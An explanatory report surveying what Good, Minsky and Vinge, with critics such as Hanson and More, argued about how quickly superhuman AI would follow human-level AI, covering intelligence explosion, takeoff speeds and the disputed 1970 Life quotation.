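# How quickly would superhuman AI follow human-level AI? The views of Minsky, Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil, Hawking and Hofstadter

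## The question and where it came from

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued since the 1950s about what would happen after someone builds a machine that thinks as well as a person. Some expect a far more capable machine to follow within days, others expect it to take decades, and a few doubt that anyone can predict how long it would take. The delay matters because it is roughly how long people would have to study the human-level machines and decide what to do about them.

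In this report, *human-level AI* means a machine that matches an ordinary person across the range of intellectual work. Older texts tend to call such a machine "human-equivalent". *Superhuman AI* means a machine well beyond the most capable people across the same range. Older texts call it "transhuman" or "ultraintelligent". The *interval* is the time between the first human-level AI and the first superhuman AI.

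Six thinkers published views on what happens after AI reaches the human level. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a mathematician and computer scientist, co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote prize-winning science fiction. Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made early machines that read print aloud and later wrote *The Singularity Is Near*. Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was the Cambridge physicist who worked out that black holes radiate. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and self-reference. They took the question and some of its vocabulary from an earlier generation, especially the British statistician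 I. J. Good.

### Arrival date and interval

How quickly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI is a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. People often confuse the two, probably because predicting an early arrival and predicting a short gap both sound like enthusiasm for the technology.

When human-level AI will arrive and how quickly superhuman AI will follow are separate questions. An invented forecaster, Anna, expects human-level AI in 2028 but superhuman AI only in 2068, because she thinks every improvement in between will need slow experiments in the physical world. Another, Boris, thinks nobody will understand the mind well enough to build human-level AI before 2090, but that whoever builds it will have a superhuman machine within a week. Boris expects a much shorter interval, but Anna still expects superhuman AI 22 years before he does. They would also plan differently,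 because Anna expects to have forty years to watch human-level machines at work before anything stronger appears, rather than the week Boris expects.

Many published forecasts address only when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes an analysis only if its author says when human-level AI, or something similar, will exist and gives substantial reasons. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil are all on the list, but its dates don't show how long any of them expected the step from human-level to superhuman AI to take.

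Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI researchers in 2012 and 2013 for the survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They separated the question of when human-level AI would arrive from the question of how soon superhuman AI would follow. For the second question, they told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence, their term for roughly human-level AI, would exist at some point, and asked how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would exist within two years of that, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Answers to the thirty-year question varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The median was 90% among people who attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 50% among respondents from the hundred most-cited researchers in the field. The polls are too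 old to be much use for judging present systems, but their wording is still worth copying because even someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away can answer the question.

### Good's argument of 1965

Good (1916–2009) worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In a 1951 warning quoted by Yorick Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing had already supposed that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He worried that people would feel humbled, even if they could still turn off the power. He did not explain in that passage how one machine might lead to the next.

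Good (1965) made the argument in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", then argued as follows.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities, so it can design better machines than people can.
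3. Conclusion: once an ultraintelligent machine exists, an "intelligence explosion" follows, in which each machine designs a better one and human intelligence falls far behind.

In Good's argument, people design the first ultraintelligent machine. If that machine is better at design than they are, it can improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. If its successor is better still at design, it can do the same. The philosopher David Chalmers, in his 2010 analysis *The Singularity*, treated Good's passage as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion.

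Good dealt with one objection, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that a machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment. A more awkward objection is that the words "any man" compare the machine with one person at a time, whereas building the first such machine would probably take a large team with a whole industry behind it. A machine could beat every member of that team at every task and still fall short of what the team did together. Good (1962) gave a partial answer in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he pointed out that machines could link up and act as a single machine, while human committees have to rely on speech. That only helps if there are enough machines, and their number depends on money and factories, which are not part of his premises.

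### The missing step and the missing speed

Good's argument starts from a machine already far beyond human ability. Human-level AI does not meet his definition, so anyone who argues that it would lead to an explosion has to show separately how it would lead to such a machine.

The two premises also don't specify a speed, although the word "explosion" suggests something sudden. Both would still be true if each new machine took twenty years to build. Nor do they establish whether each gain is bigger or smaller than the last, a question that models of growth address.

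Good did address the first step. B. V. Bowden, a British computing pioneer, had remarked on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good granted that such a machine would be poor value. But he thought it "fairly probable" that, if anyone could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He gave no reasoning for the figure there. It also doesn't show how quickly the step would happen, because doubling a budget might take a month or a decade.

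The 1962 essay gives more of an argument. Good observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of which involved human forms. He concluded that the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from lizard to baby would cost many times as much, but going from an ordinary baby to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to the cost. The builders could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

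This is suggestive but loose. Evolution was not directed towards producing Newton, and the time it took over each stage need not match the effort an engineer would need. The machine would also have to be educated before it could design anything, and Good did not estimate how long that would take. In a note he allowed that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, though he thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence has no ceiling. In another note he said that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", but he gave no figure.

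Good came closest to stating a speed in the earliest of these texts, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half (about 13 to 30 years). He argued separately that the world would pass from having no good machine to having plenty of superb ones after "only a very short transition period", because no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size". He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this period and give people a chance to adapt.

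The premise about usefulness has proved wrong. Chess programs, translation software and search engines had many users long before any machine came near human-level intelligence. By Good's reasoning, this should make the transition longer, although it might still be short for some other reason.

Good kept changing his prediction of when an ultraintelligent machine would arrive. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not before the end of the century, and AI Impacts lists a 1970 article in which he predicted 1993, give or take a decade. He described the intelligence explosion in his texts of 1959, 1962 and 1965. The years he named passed without such a machine, which counts against his forecasts of when it would arrive. This is not evidence either way about how quickly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI, because human-level AI had not yet arrived.

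Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage in *Technological Singularity* and added the step from human-level to superhuman AI. He had "little doubt" that once people had built human-level AI, they could construct more intelligent beings "shortly thereafter". Chalmers made it a separate premise that AI more intelligent than any human will come "soon after" human-level AI unless something prevents it. His "soon after" can mean decades, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still agree, or very nearly agree, with Anna about the length of the interval.

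### Von Neumann's "singularity"

The debate's other famous word, "singularity", has a separate origin. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers, died in 1957, and his friend Stanisław Ulam published a long tribute the next year. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/*x* does at zero.

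Ulam's sentence is about technical progress in general, and it gives no support for reading the remark as an early forecast of superhuman AI. It contains nothing about thinking machines, a human level for a machine to pass, or one machine designing another. It is also second-hand, and Ulam did not record which of them said what. When Vinge quoted the passage, he observed that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind.

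The difference matters for the interval. Nuclear weapons or some new biology might bring human affairs to such a point without AI, and machines might pass the human level so gradually that daily life continued without a break. Vinge and Kurzweil each later adopted the word "singularity" for an idea of their own, and they mean slightly different things by it.

### Soft and hard takeoff

People now usually discuss the interval as a *takeoff*. Vinge (2005) distinguished two sorts in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. A *soft takeoff* is a transition to superhuman AI that takes years, possibly with no agreed beginning or end. A *hard takeoff* takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours", and has no obvious precursors.

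Other writers put the boundaries elsewhere. In a 2014 book, Bostrom measured takeoff as the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives his ranges as decades to centuries for "slow", months to years for "moderate" and minutes to days for "fast". The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades, and a hard one as one that lasts minutes to months. A six-month transition is therefore hard by the wiki's standard and moderate by Bostrom's, and it fits neither of Vinge's descriptions. Because the labels vary this much, it is safer to give the length of time.

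The number also depends on which AIs mark the start and end of the period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of what happens if AI laboratories slow down, uses a takeoff period of 18 months, a figure from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. That period runs from an AI that automates the engineering of machine learning systems to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. The first of these is not human-level AI as defined above, because it could do all of that engineering and still be worse than an ordinary person at many other things.

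The 18-month figure also depends on the assumption that a laboratory works at full speed, with half of its computing power going to research on new capabilities and 5 percent to safety. In the model, a laboratory that slows down knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability and spends more months there, which is close to what Good hoped for in 1958.

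## Marvin Minsky: machines that educate themselves

Marvin Minsky required less of a machine than Good, whose intelligence explosion could start only with one already far more capable than any person. In an article on artificial intelligence for the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*, Minsky argued that a program could improve itself substantially if it had a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and could recognise improvements. It could then work on its own improvement as it would on any other problem. The programs of 1966 could only improve programs much simpler than themselves, but Minsky saw no inherent reason for that limit to last. Once programs had a real capacity for self-improvement, he wrote, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". *Scientific American* republished the passage fifty years later in *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*.

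The magazine cut the sentences most relevant to the interval between human-level and superhuman AI, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes them in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Minsky expected that as the machine improved both itself and its model of itself, people would begin to see the phenomena they associate with words like "intuition" and "intelligence". He found it "hard to say how close we are to this threshold".

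Minsky's threshold therefore seems to come before human-level AI. A machine that has just crossed it does not yet show what people would call intelligence, but acquires it by improving itself. It would already be improving quickly when it reached the human level, and nothing in Minsky's account would make it slow down there. He did not draw that conclusion explicitly, though, and "rapid" is imprecise, since a process can be rapid by the standards of evolution and still take centuries.

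Improvements can also be hard to recognise. A programmer can time a program that does one job, or count its errors. But as Yampolskiy points out, a change to a general-purpose program may make it better at one kind of work and worse at another, which makes it hard to call the new version an improvement. A machine with wider abilities would need more testing, and so more time, for each round of changes.

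### The forecast in *Life* magazine

Four years later, on 20 November 1970, the American weekly *Life* published Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then start to educate itself "with fantastic speed" and reach genius level in a few months, "and a few months after that its powers will be incalculable".

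A genius is still human, so superhuman AI arrives only at the end of the second "few months". If "a few" means three to six, the interval is six months to a year.

Darrach asked other researchers about the prediction, and many thought the timetable somewhat wishful. "Give us 15 years" was a common reply. They were objecting to the date when human-level AI would arrive, and Darrach did not report what any of them thought about the months of rapid improvement that were supposed to follow.

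Later in the article Darrach described a different route, in which computers design other computers. It began modestly in chemistry, when the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, working at Stanford with Edward Feigenbaum, grew tired of writing a new program for every problem and wondered whether he could teach the computer to write them itself. After some early success, he was convinced that computers would do this in any field in the reasonably near future. Researchers at Project MAC, the computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where Minsky worked, took the idea further. They reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would lead "in fairly short order" to one able to design and build a machine far more intelligent than itself, and so on indefinitely. Darrach quoted Minsky only as saying "I'm afraid the spiral could get out of control" and credited the reasoning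 to "the men at Project MAC" as a group.

The two routes could run at quite different speeds. A machine that educates itself needs material to learn from and time to learn it, while one that designs a better computer has to wait until people or machines have built it. The spiral could still be quick if the successor were only a new program for the same computer, but the Project MAC researchers also had new hardware in mind.

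### Did Minsky say it?

Minsky disowned the quotation. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) gathered the evidence for this while reviewing early AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Daniel Crevier reported in his 1993 history of AI that Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, another AI historian, wrote that he produced a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said that Darrach's quotation was "made up".

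There are good reasons to distrust Darrach's reporting in general. His article opens with him following the robot down a corridor, but Bert Raphael, one of the scientists in charge of the robot, told McCorduck that the team had been changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for Darrach. Raphael also complained of direct quotations that were "imaginary or completely out of context". Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely negotiate straight corridors.

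The arrival date also fits badly with what Minsky said elsewhere. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation". It would be odd for him to shorten his estimate from a generation to three years by 1970 and then return to longer ones.

None of this proves that Darrach invented the whole thing. In 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anybody had a copy of the rebuttal, so it is unclear which sentences Minsky contested at the time or whether he offered a different forecast. Minsky was also a provocative talker. In *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, the science writer John Horgan recalled that before a 1993 interview, a former associate advised him that "if he doesn't say it three times you shouldn't use it". Minsky may have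 said something of the kind to Darrach without meaning it as a forecast.

We can safely attribute to Minsky the idea that a machine would improve rapidly once it could work on itself, because he had published it in a 1966 article. But he didn't say in that article, or in his later essays on the subject, that this would take only months. The source for an interval of under a year is Darrach.

### Learning to learn

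Minsky (1982) gave his fullest explanation of why learning might speed up in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, an essay that starts with human genius. He doubted that geniuses are basically different from other people. He thought the simplest explanation of why some people learn so much so well is that they have come across better ways to learn.

Minsky's example is a child playing with a pail and sand. Usually the child wants to fill the pail. But a child who becomes interested in how to learn better may find a method that makes all later learning easier, including the search for still better methods. Minsky thought this could lead to "exponential learning growth" and eventually to a qualitative change. He suggested that most children never start because the benefit takes so long to arrive.

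"Exponential" growth can be slow. A child who became 1% better at learning every week would learn about 180 times as quickly after ten years, while one who became 1% better every month would learn only 3.3 times as quickly. Minsky did not specify a rate.

People don't seem to run away like this, and Minsky himself supplied the evidence twelve years later. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) remarked that even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as quickly as everyone else. He cited Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who reviewed many memory experiments and found that nobody could learn and retain more than about two bits per second for long. If learning to learn does compound in children, it must soon reach a limit.

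Minsky blamed the brain, which he considered terribly slow and which must have a finite capacity. In 1982 he had already observed that evolution must have constrained how brains are wired, whereas people can wire machines however they wish. This matters because a machine that only acquired better study habits might level off as prodigies do. To keep improving, it would have to be able to change its hardware, or at least the basic design of its program.

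Software can level off too. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. If someone applied it to its own code, he supposes, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The program gets faster, but its methods stay the same, so it never finds anything it would have missed before. Minsky's child avoids this limit because it gets better at finding improvements. Minsky thought that machines could do this too. Some programs of the time already understood a little about how simpler programs worked. Once people knew how to give machines enough common sense to understand programs like themselves, he saw "no special problem" in giving them the insight to change and improve themselves.

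The 1982 essay also gives a separate reason to expect a short interval, or at least a short first part of it. Minsky believed that any ordinary person who can follow a conversation already has most of what a genius has. He also thought that common sense was more complicated than much expert knowledge. James Slagle's 1961 program solved calculus problems well enough to get an A in an MIT exam, using only about a hundred facts, but researchers took until about 1970 to build robot programs that could see and stack children's blocks. On this view, giving a machine an ordinary person's abilities is most of the work of building a genius. Good relied on much the same intuition in his remark about the small extra cost of "the baby Newton".

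The argument is plausible for the step from average to genius, and it would make the first "few months" in *Life* seem less strange. It doesn't support the further claim that a machine would go on to surpass every human being. That claim depends on the compounding, for which Minsky had no measurements.

### Self-improving programs and faster minds

How soon superhuman AI followed human-level AI would also depend on whether people allowed machines to improve themselves. In 1982 Minsky was unsure that this would be wise, and he left future generations to decide whether to build machines "better" than people. If they chose not to, human-level AI might exist for a long time without being surpassed.

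Minsky (1984), in *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, thought that people would want to build programs that "make themselves grow increasingly powerful, by self-evolving methods". He expected this to be the last step in a change in programming, after users had begun to express what they wanted through gestures and examples and large intelligent programs wrote the code. People would be tempted to take that step to gain power, and to save themselves the effort of working out exactly what they wanted. This suggests they would not wait long once they knew how, but Minsky gave no timescale. The web version of the afterword differs considerably from the original, so some of the wording may be later than 1984.

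The 1993 interview adds little about speed. Horgan reported Minsky's view that people might be reaching their limits as scientists but would "soon" create much smarter machines to carry on the work. The word "soon" comes from Horgan's paraphrase, not a direct quotation. Horgan's revised version of the profile, *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (2026), instead describes machines that "can surpass us as scientists", which is a lower standard. In both versions, "soon" counts from 1993, not from the arrival of human-level AI. Minsky also suggested, half-heartedly by Horgan's account, that such machines might try to comprehend themselves as they kept evolving.

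Minsky wrote in the 1994 essay that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, so engineers could design minds that think a million times faster than people do. Half a minute would seem as long to such a mind as a year does to a person. Ten years of study would take it about five minutes, if study required only thinking.

Minsky was comparing chips with brain cells. A program may need many chip operations in sequence to do what many brain cells do at once, so the first human-level AI might run no faster than a person, or much slower. Minsky did not estimate how long AI would then take to reach the millionfold speed.

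Much of the 1994 essay is about people rather than separate machines. Minsky expected researchers to attach new devices to the brain as they learned how each part worked, and eventually to replace all of it. If superhuman intelligence came about this way, there might be no moment when a machine first matched a person, and so no point from which to measure how long superhuman AI took to follow.

When Minsky wrote in the essay that progress "should be swift", he was referring to manufacturing after the invention of a general-purpose machine that assembles things atom by atom. If such a machine took a week to copy itself, thirty doublings would produce a billion copies in less than a year. Minsky also calculated that a million construction machines, each making a thousand parts per second, could build something with as many components as a brain in minutes (a trillion parts would take about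 17). This would largely remove the wait for new hardware in the Project MAC spiral, but nobody had invented the assembler when Minsky wrote.

### A later arrival, but no longer interval

Minsky pushed back his predicted date for human-level AI over the years. By 1981 he was quoting his colleague John McCarthy's estimate that a truly intelligent machine could take "four to 400 years". He later said he had held this view around 1970 as well, although Muehlhauser could find no record of it before 1981. In 1982 he expected it to be "a long time" before people learned enough about common sense to make machines as smart as themselves.

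In *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, a November 2010 interview for the American television series NOVA, Minsky would not name a date and said everything depended on the economy. He recalled that in 1956 he and his colleagues had thought it might take thirty or forty years, and he still believed it could have happened. He complained that universities had stopped expanding around 1980 and professors were living longer, so students who might have gone into basic research had nowhere to go. Those who did find posts, he said, were mostly looking for a single method to solve every problem. He thought someone might combine the methods in the near future, "or maybe it's two generations away".

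Minsky did not lengthen the interval to match in any of these later texts. He had no figure of his own to lengthen, since he had disowned the only one in print. His reasons for the delay do not imply a longer interval either. A shortage of university posts holds up people trying to build human-level AI, but it would matter much less to a machine that could do the research itself.

Minsky's remark about combining methods suggests, if anything, a shorter gap between human-level and superhuman AI. He told NOVA that a modern computer could find every rhyme among 20,000 words in a hundredth of a second, while no machine had the common sense of a four- or five-year-old. If common sense is the last human ability that machines acquire, the first machine to match an ordinary person at everything will already be far better than any person at many things.

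## Vernor Vinge: a runaway once the threshold is crossed

Vernor Vinge, whose novella *True Names* carried Minsky's afterword, put figures on the change he expected. Between 1993 and 2008 he mentioned a day or two, less than 100 hours, and a few hours. These figures are certainly his, unlike the months in *Life*. Most of them don't measure the step from human-level to superhuman AI, though they are easy to misread that way.

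Vinge called a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list on his website. In its opening, quoted under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he wrote that "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own", after which the world would pass far beyond human understanding. "Soon" refers to when such intelligences will arrive. The passage doesn't mention a human-level machine, so it gives no interval between human-level and superhuman AI.

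### The case of 1993

Vinge (1993) set out the argument properly in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored in March of that year. (The *Technological Singularity* quoted earlier is a slightly changed magazine version.) He reasoned roughly as follows.

1. If people can build a human-level machine at all, they can build a more intelligent one shortly thereafter.
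2. When minds greater than human ones drive progress, progress will be much faster.
3. Progress includes building still more intelligent minds, so each of these will follow on a shorter time scale than the last.

The last step is Good's intelligence explosion with a claim about speed added. The first step is the one that bears on the interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Vinge gave no argument for it there, observing only that the controversy was mostly about whether anyone could build a human-level machine. He took the same position about two years later in Kelly's *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary*, saying that if we made machines as smart as people, it was "only a small leap to imagine" that smarter ones would come soon after.

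*Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, gives a better view of Vinge's reasoning. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that living neurons do something ordinary computers cannot. Vinge answered that if there is such a trick, engineers can master it too, perhaps after some extra decades of research. Then he asked, "What do you build five months after that!" A delay of decades in reaching human-level AI did not change what he expected to follow. This puts him close to Boris, the invented forecaster who expected human-level AI to arrive late and superhuman AI to follow very soon after. Vinge seems to have assumed that whatever finally got researchers to the human level would also carry them past it, with no new obstacle just above.

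Vinge argued by analogy that progress would speed up. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tries out each variation on living creatures. People can test ideas in their heads and drop the bad ones before acting on them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such tests at far higher speeds would take us into a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

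Vinge wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and in the next sentence that developments people had expected in a million years would probably happen in the next century. Later he asked what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity arrives, and said he could offer only analogies. For Vinge the Singularity is the arrival of superhuman intelligence, so that month or day comes after the interval between human-level and superhuman AI has ended. The same is true of the paper's abstract, in which the human era ends "shortly after" people gain the means to create superhuman intelligence. Only "shortly thereafter" in the first step describes the interval itself, and Vinge attached no number to it.

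One passage does imply almost no interval between human-level and superhuman AI. Vinge expected the arrival of superhuman AI to surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined them protesting that their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. In that story, a single adjustment turns a system that does nothing of interest into a mind beyond ours, so nobody ever has a human-level machine to study.

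### Late software and spare computing power

The paper's best reason for expecting a short interval is in a less noticed passage. Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers had *hardware parity*, meaning as much computing power as a human brain. Someone might manage it on weaker machines by accepting a literally slow mind, but he considered this far-fetched. He thought it much more likely that the software would be tricky to write, with many false starts. If so, he wrote, self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment".

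Vinge brought this up to explain why sceptics would seem to be right for a while. But it also means that a harder software problem would delay human-level AI and make the change afterwards more abrupt, because the first human-level program would have more computing power to spare. Suppose that computers double in power every eighteen months and that the software comes fifteen years after hardware parity. Computers would have doubled in power ten times by then, so the program would have about a thousand times the power it needed. Its owners could run it a thousand times faster than a person thinks, or run a thousand copies, without waiting for new chips.

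Nobody knew when computers would match the power of the human brain. At a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years. A minority thought that the largest computers of the day already had at least a thousandth of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believe, in which case the brain could be ten billion times more powerful than those computers. Vinge conceded that if this was true, we might never see a Singularity.

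The argument also assumes that the first successful program needs no more computing than a brain does. A program that researchers find by trial and error might be very wasteful, and might work only because it can use the whole surplus. Vinge himself came to expect something like this. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, given to computer systems specialists, Vinge (2005) predicted that software near the Singularity would waste so many resources that the most extravagant programmers of 2005 would look frugal. If the first human-level program is that wasteful, much of the head start disappears, at least until somebody finds a way to run it with less computing.

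### Fast minds and different minds

Spare computing power makes a mind faster, but not obviously better. Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs faster *weak superhumanity*. His example was a mind thinking a million times faster than people, the same factor Minsky used a year later. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 years of thought. Elsewhere in the essay, Vinge wrote that a mind whose capacity never grows would start to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

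*Strong superhumanity* means a mind that differs from a human one in kind, not only in speed. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a millionfold speed those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the dog would presumably still lack human abilities such as algebra.

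A machine that matched an ordinary person but ran a thousand times faster would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. But if that person could not have invented calculus in any length of time, neither could the machine, and it would be odd to describe it as well beyond the most capable people. The hardware surplus could therefore produce weak superhumanity almost at once and still leave superhuman AI, in the sense used here, some way off. Vinge granted part of this in 1998, when he wrote that if engineers copied human minds into computers and merely sped them up, the copies would not become much greater within themselves, although people outside would see a form of superhumanity.

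A faster mind may be able to become a smarter one. In an aside in the longer version of the dog passage, Vinge allows that a dog mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. A dog can't do the rewiring, but a fast human-level machine might be able to, since some ordinary people can learn to do AI research. How much its speed would help depends on how much of that research is thinking and how much is waiting for results.

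### The objections of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought people talked about the Singularity a great deal without examining it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on a mailing list. Good, Minsky and Moravec were invited but were not among the thirteen.

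The philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would come and agreed that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily, but he doubted that strong superhumanity would follow quickly and almost automatically. He argued that fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would still have limited imaginations. He also pointed out that human beings already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not managed to raise themselves to a higher level. He thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

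The remark about cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they can't copy their own brains, change the wiring and compare the results, while a program could do something like this with its own code. The point about experiments is good, but Vinge did not really answer it. He replied that most people he had spoken to found human-level AI harder to believe in than the jump beyond it, and described how research might fail to reach even the human level. On the speed of the transition, he referred More to his answer to another contributor, and added that he expected it to be "superfast" but hoped it would be slow, because that would be much safer.

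Hanson argued against the idea that smarter designers must work on ever shorter time scales. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter, and who does every task 1% faster after each success. If the first improvement took a week, an endless series of them would take only 101 weeks, and the engineer's intelligence would grow without limit. (Vinge denied claiming that anything would become infinite.) This requires each improvement to be as easy as the last, but Hanson expected engineers to make the easy improvements first. He observed that computers had for decades made chip designers much more capable, yet Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had not accelerated, because design had also become harder.

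Vinge's reply to Hanson was about whether people could understand superhuman minds. He gave some ground there, but the argument about speed went unanswered. In the mailing-list discussion, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, called timing the central issue. Most people would accept that superhuman AI might appear and transform the world at some point in the next billion years, he wrote, and Vinge was saying that the transformation would take just a few. As Hanson understood it, Vinge's only support was the analogy with natural selection, which seemed to amount to a claim that progress speeds up when the processors involved do. He saw two problems with that:

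- Progress became much faster over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although brains ran at the same speed throughout.
- Computers became much faster over the last century, and the rate of progress hardly rose.

The history of computers is poor evidence against Vinge, because faster computers save little time while people do the thinking in research and computers only do the calculations. Human history is a bigger problem for his view. Early humans could already run trials in their heads, yet most of the acceleration still took tens of thousands of years, presumably because they also needed language, writing, tools and enough other people. If superhuman minds need their own equivalents of these, the analogy supports a great change eventually, but not a fast one.

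### A hard takeoff or none

Nine days after Hanson's message, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, told the list which outcomes he thought most likely, though he called it really foolish to bet. He ranked a very hard takeoff first, arising from huge numbers of small networked processors. His second choice was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Human enhancement tied for third with a merger of humanity and its machines into something like a single organism, which he expected to be very gentle.

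The ranking is unusual because it puts the fastest outcome first and failure second. This order makes sense if software is the one real obstacle, since faster computers don't help until somebody can write the program, and by then the computers are already fast enough. Vinge's scheme hardly includes a world that reaches human-level AI and then stays near that level for a long time. Even his soft takeoff lasts only years, so Anna's forty-year interval would not easily fit.

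In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, the source of the earlier definitions of soft and hard takeoff, Vinge placed Ray Kurzweil, Moravec and the novelist Charles Stross on the soft side. His reference for the hard side was a story, Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983), but he considered a hard takeoff plausible and even likely. He thought it could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as an accidental marketing success, or at the climax of an arms race, and he found it very difficult to be optimistic about any of these.

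Vinge had not settled on which route would be fast. In 1998 he considered networks of small processors the most likely source of a very hard takeoff. By April 2005 he was using them as an example of a soft takeoff, in which people might have time to plan and to build good relations with the new minds. He had told Hanson's contributors that his conjectures and scenarios were not consistent with one another, as one would expect of scenarios.

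He placed his hopes in *intelligence amplification*, which means raising human ability through computers, networks or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. In 1993 he had argued that this was probably the easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and that people were already doing it without noticing. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments to see what they could do together.

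By 2005 Vinge valued amplification mainly because it might let researchers keep up as events approached the runaway. He admitted that it might not slow the transition, but thought it offered some thoughtful control however long the transition took, with large numbers of people following events over the internet. He also took seriously his friend Mike Gannis's warning that amplified humans would bring millions of years of violent evolutionary history with them, while machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. In 1998 he had said that amplification could develop slowly and then explosively, so it doesn't guarantee a soft takeoff.

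### If the software never comes

At a seminar on long-term thinking in February 2007, Vinge spoke about the outcome he ranked second. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future, but described an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write the software. People use bigger computers to attempt bigger projects, which fail so badly that they have to abandon them. Demand for better hardware falls because no one can make use of it. Manufacturers slow down, Moore's law ends without having reached any physical barrier, and materials research stagnates for lack of new computers. Vinge had earlier suggested that software improves only as the logarithm of hardware, which would produce this result.

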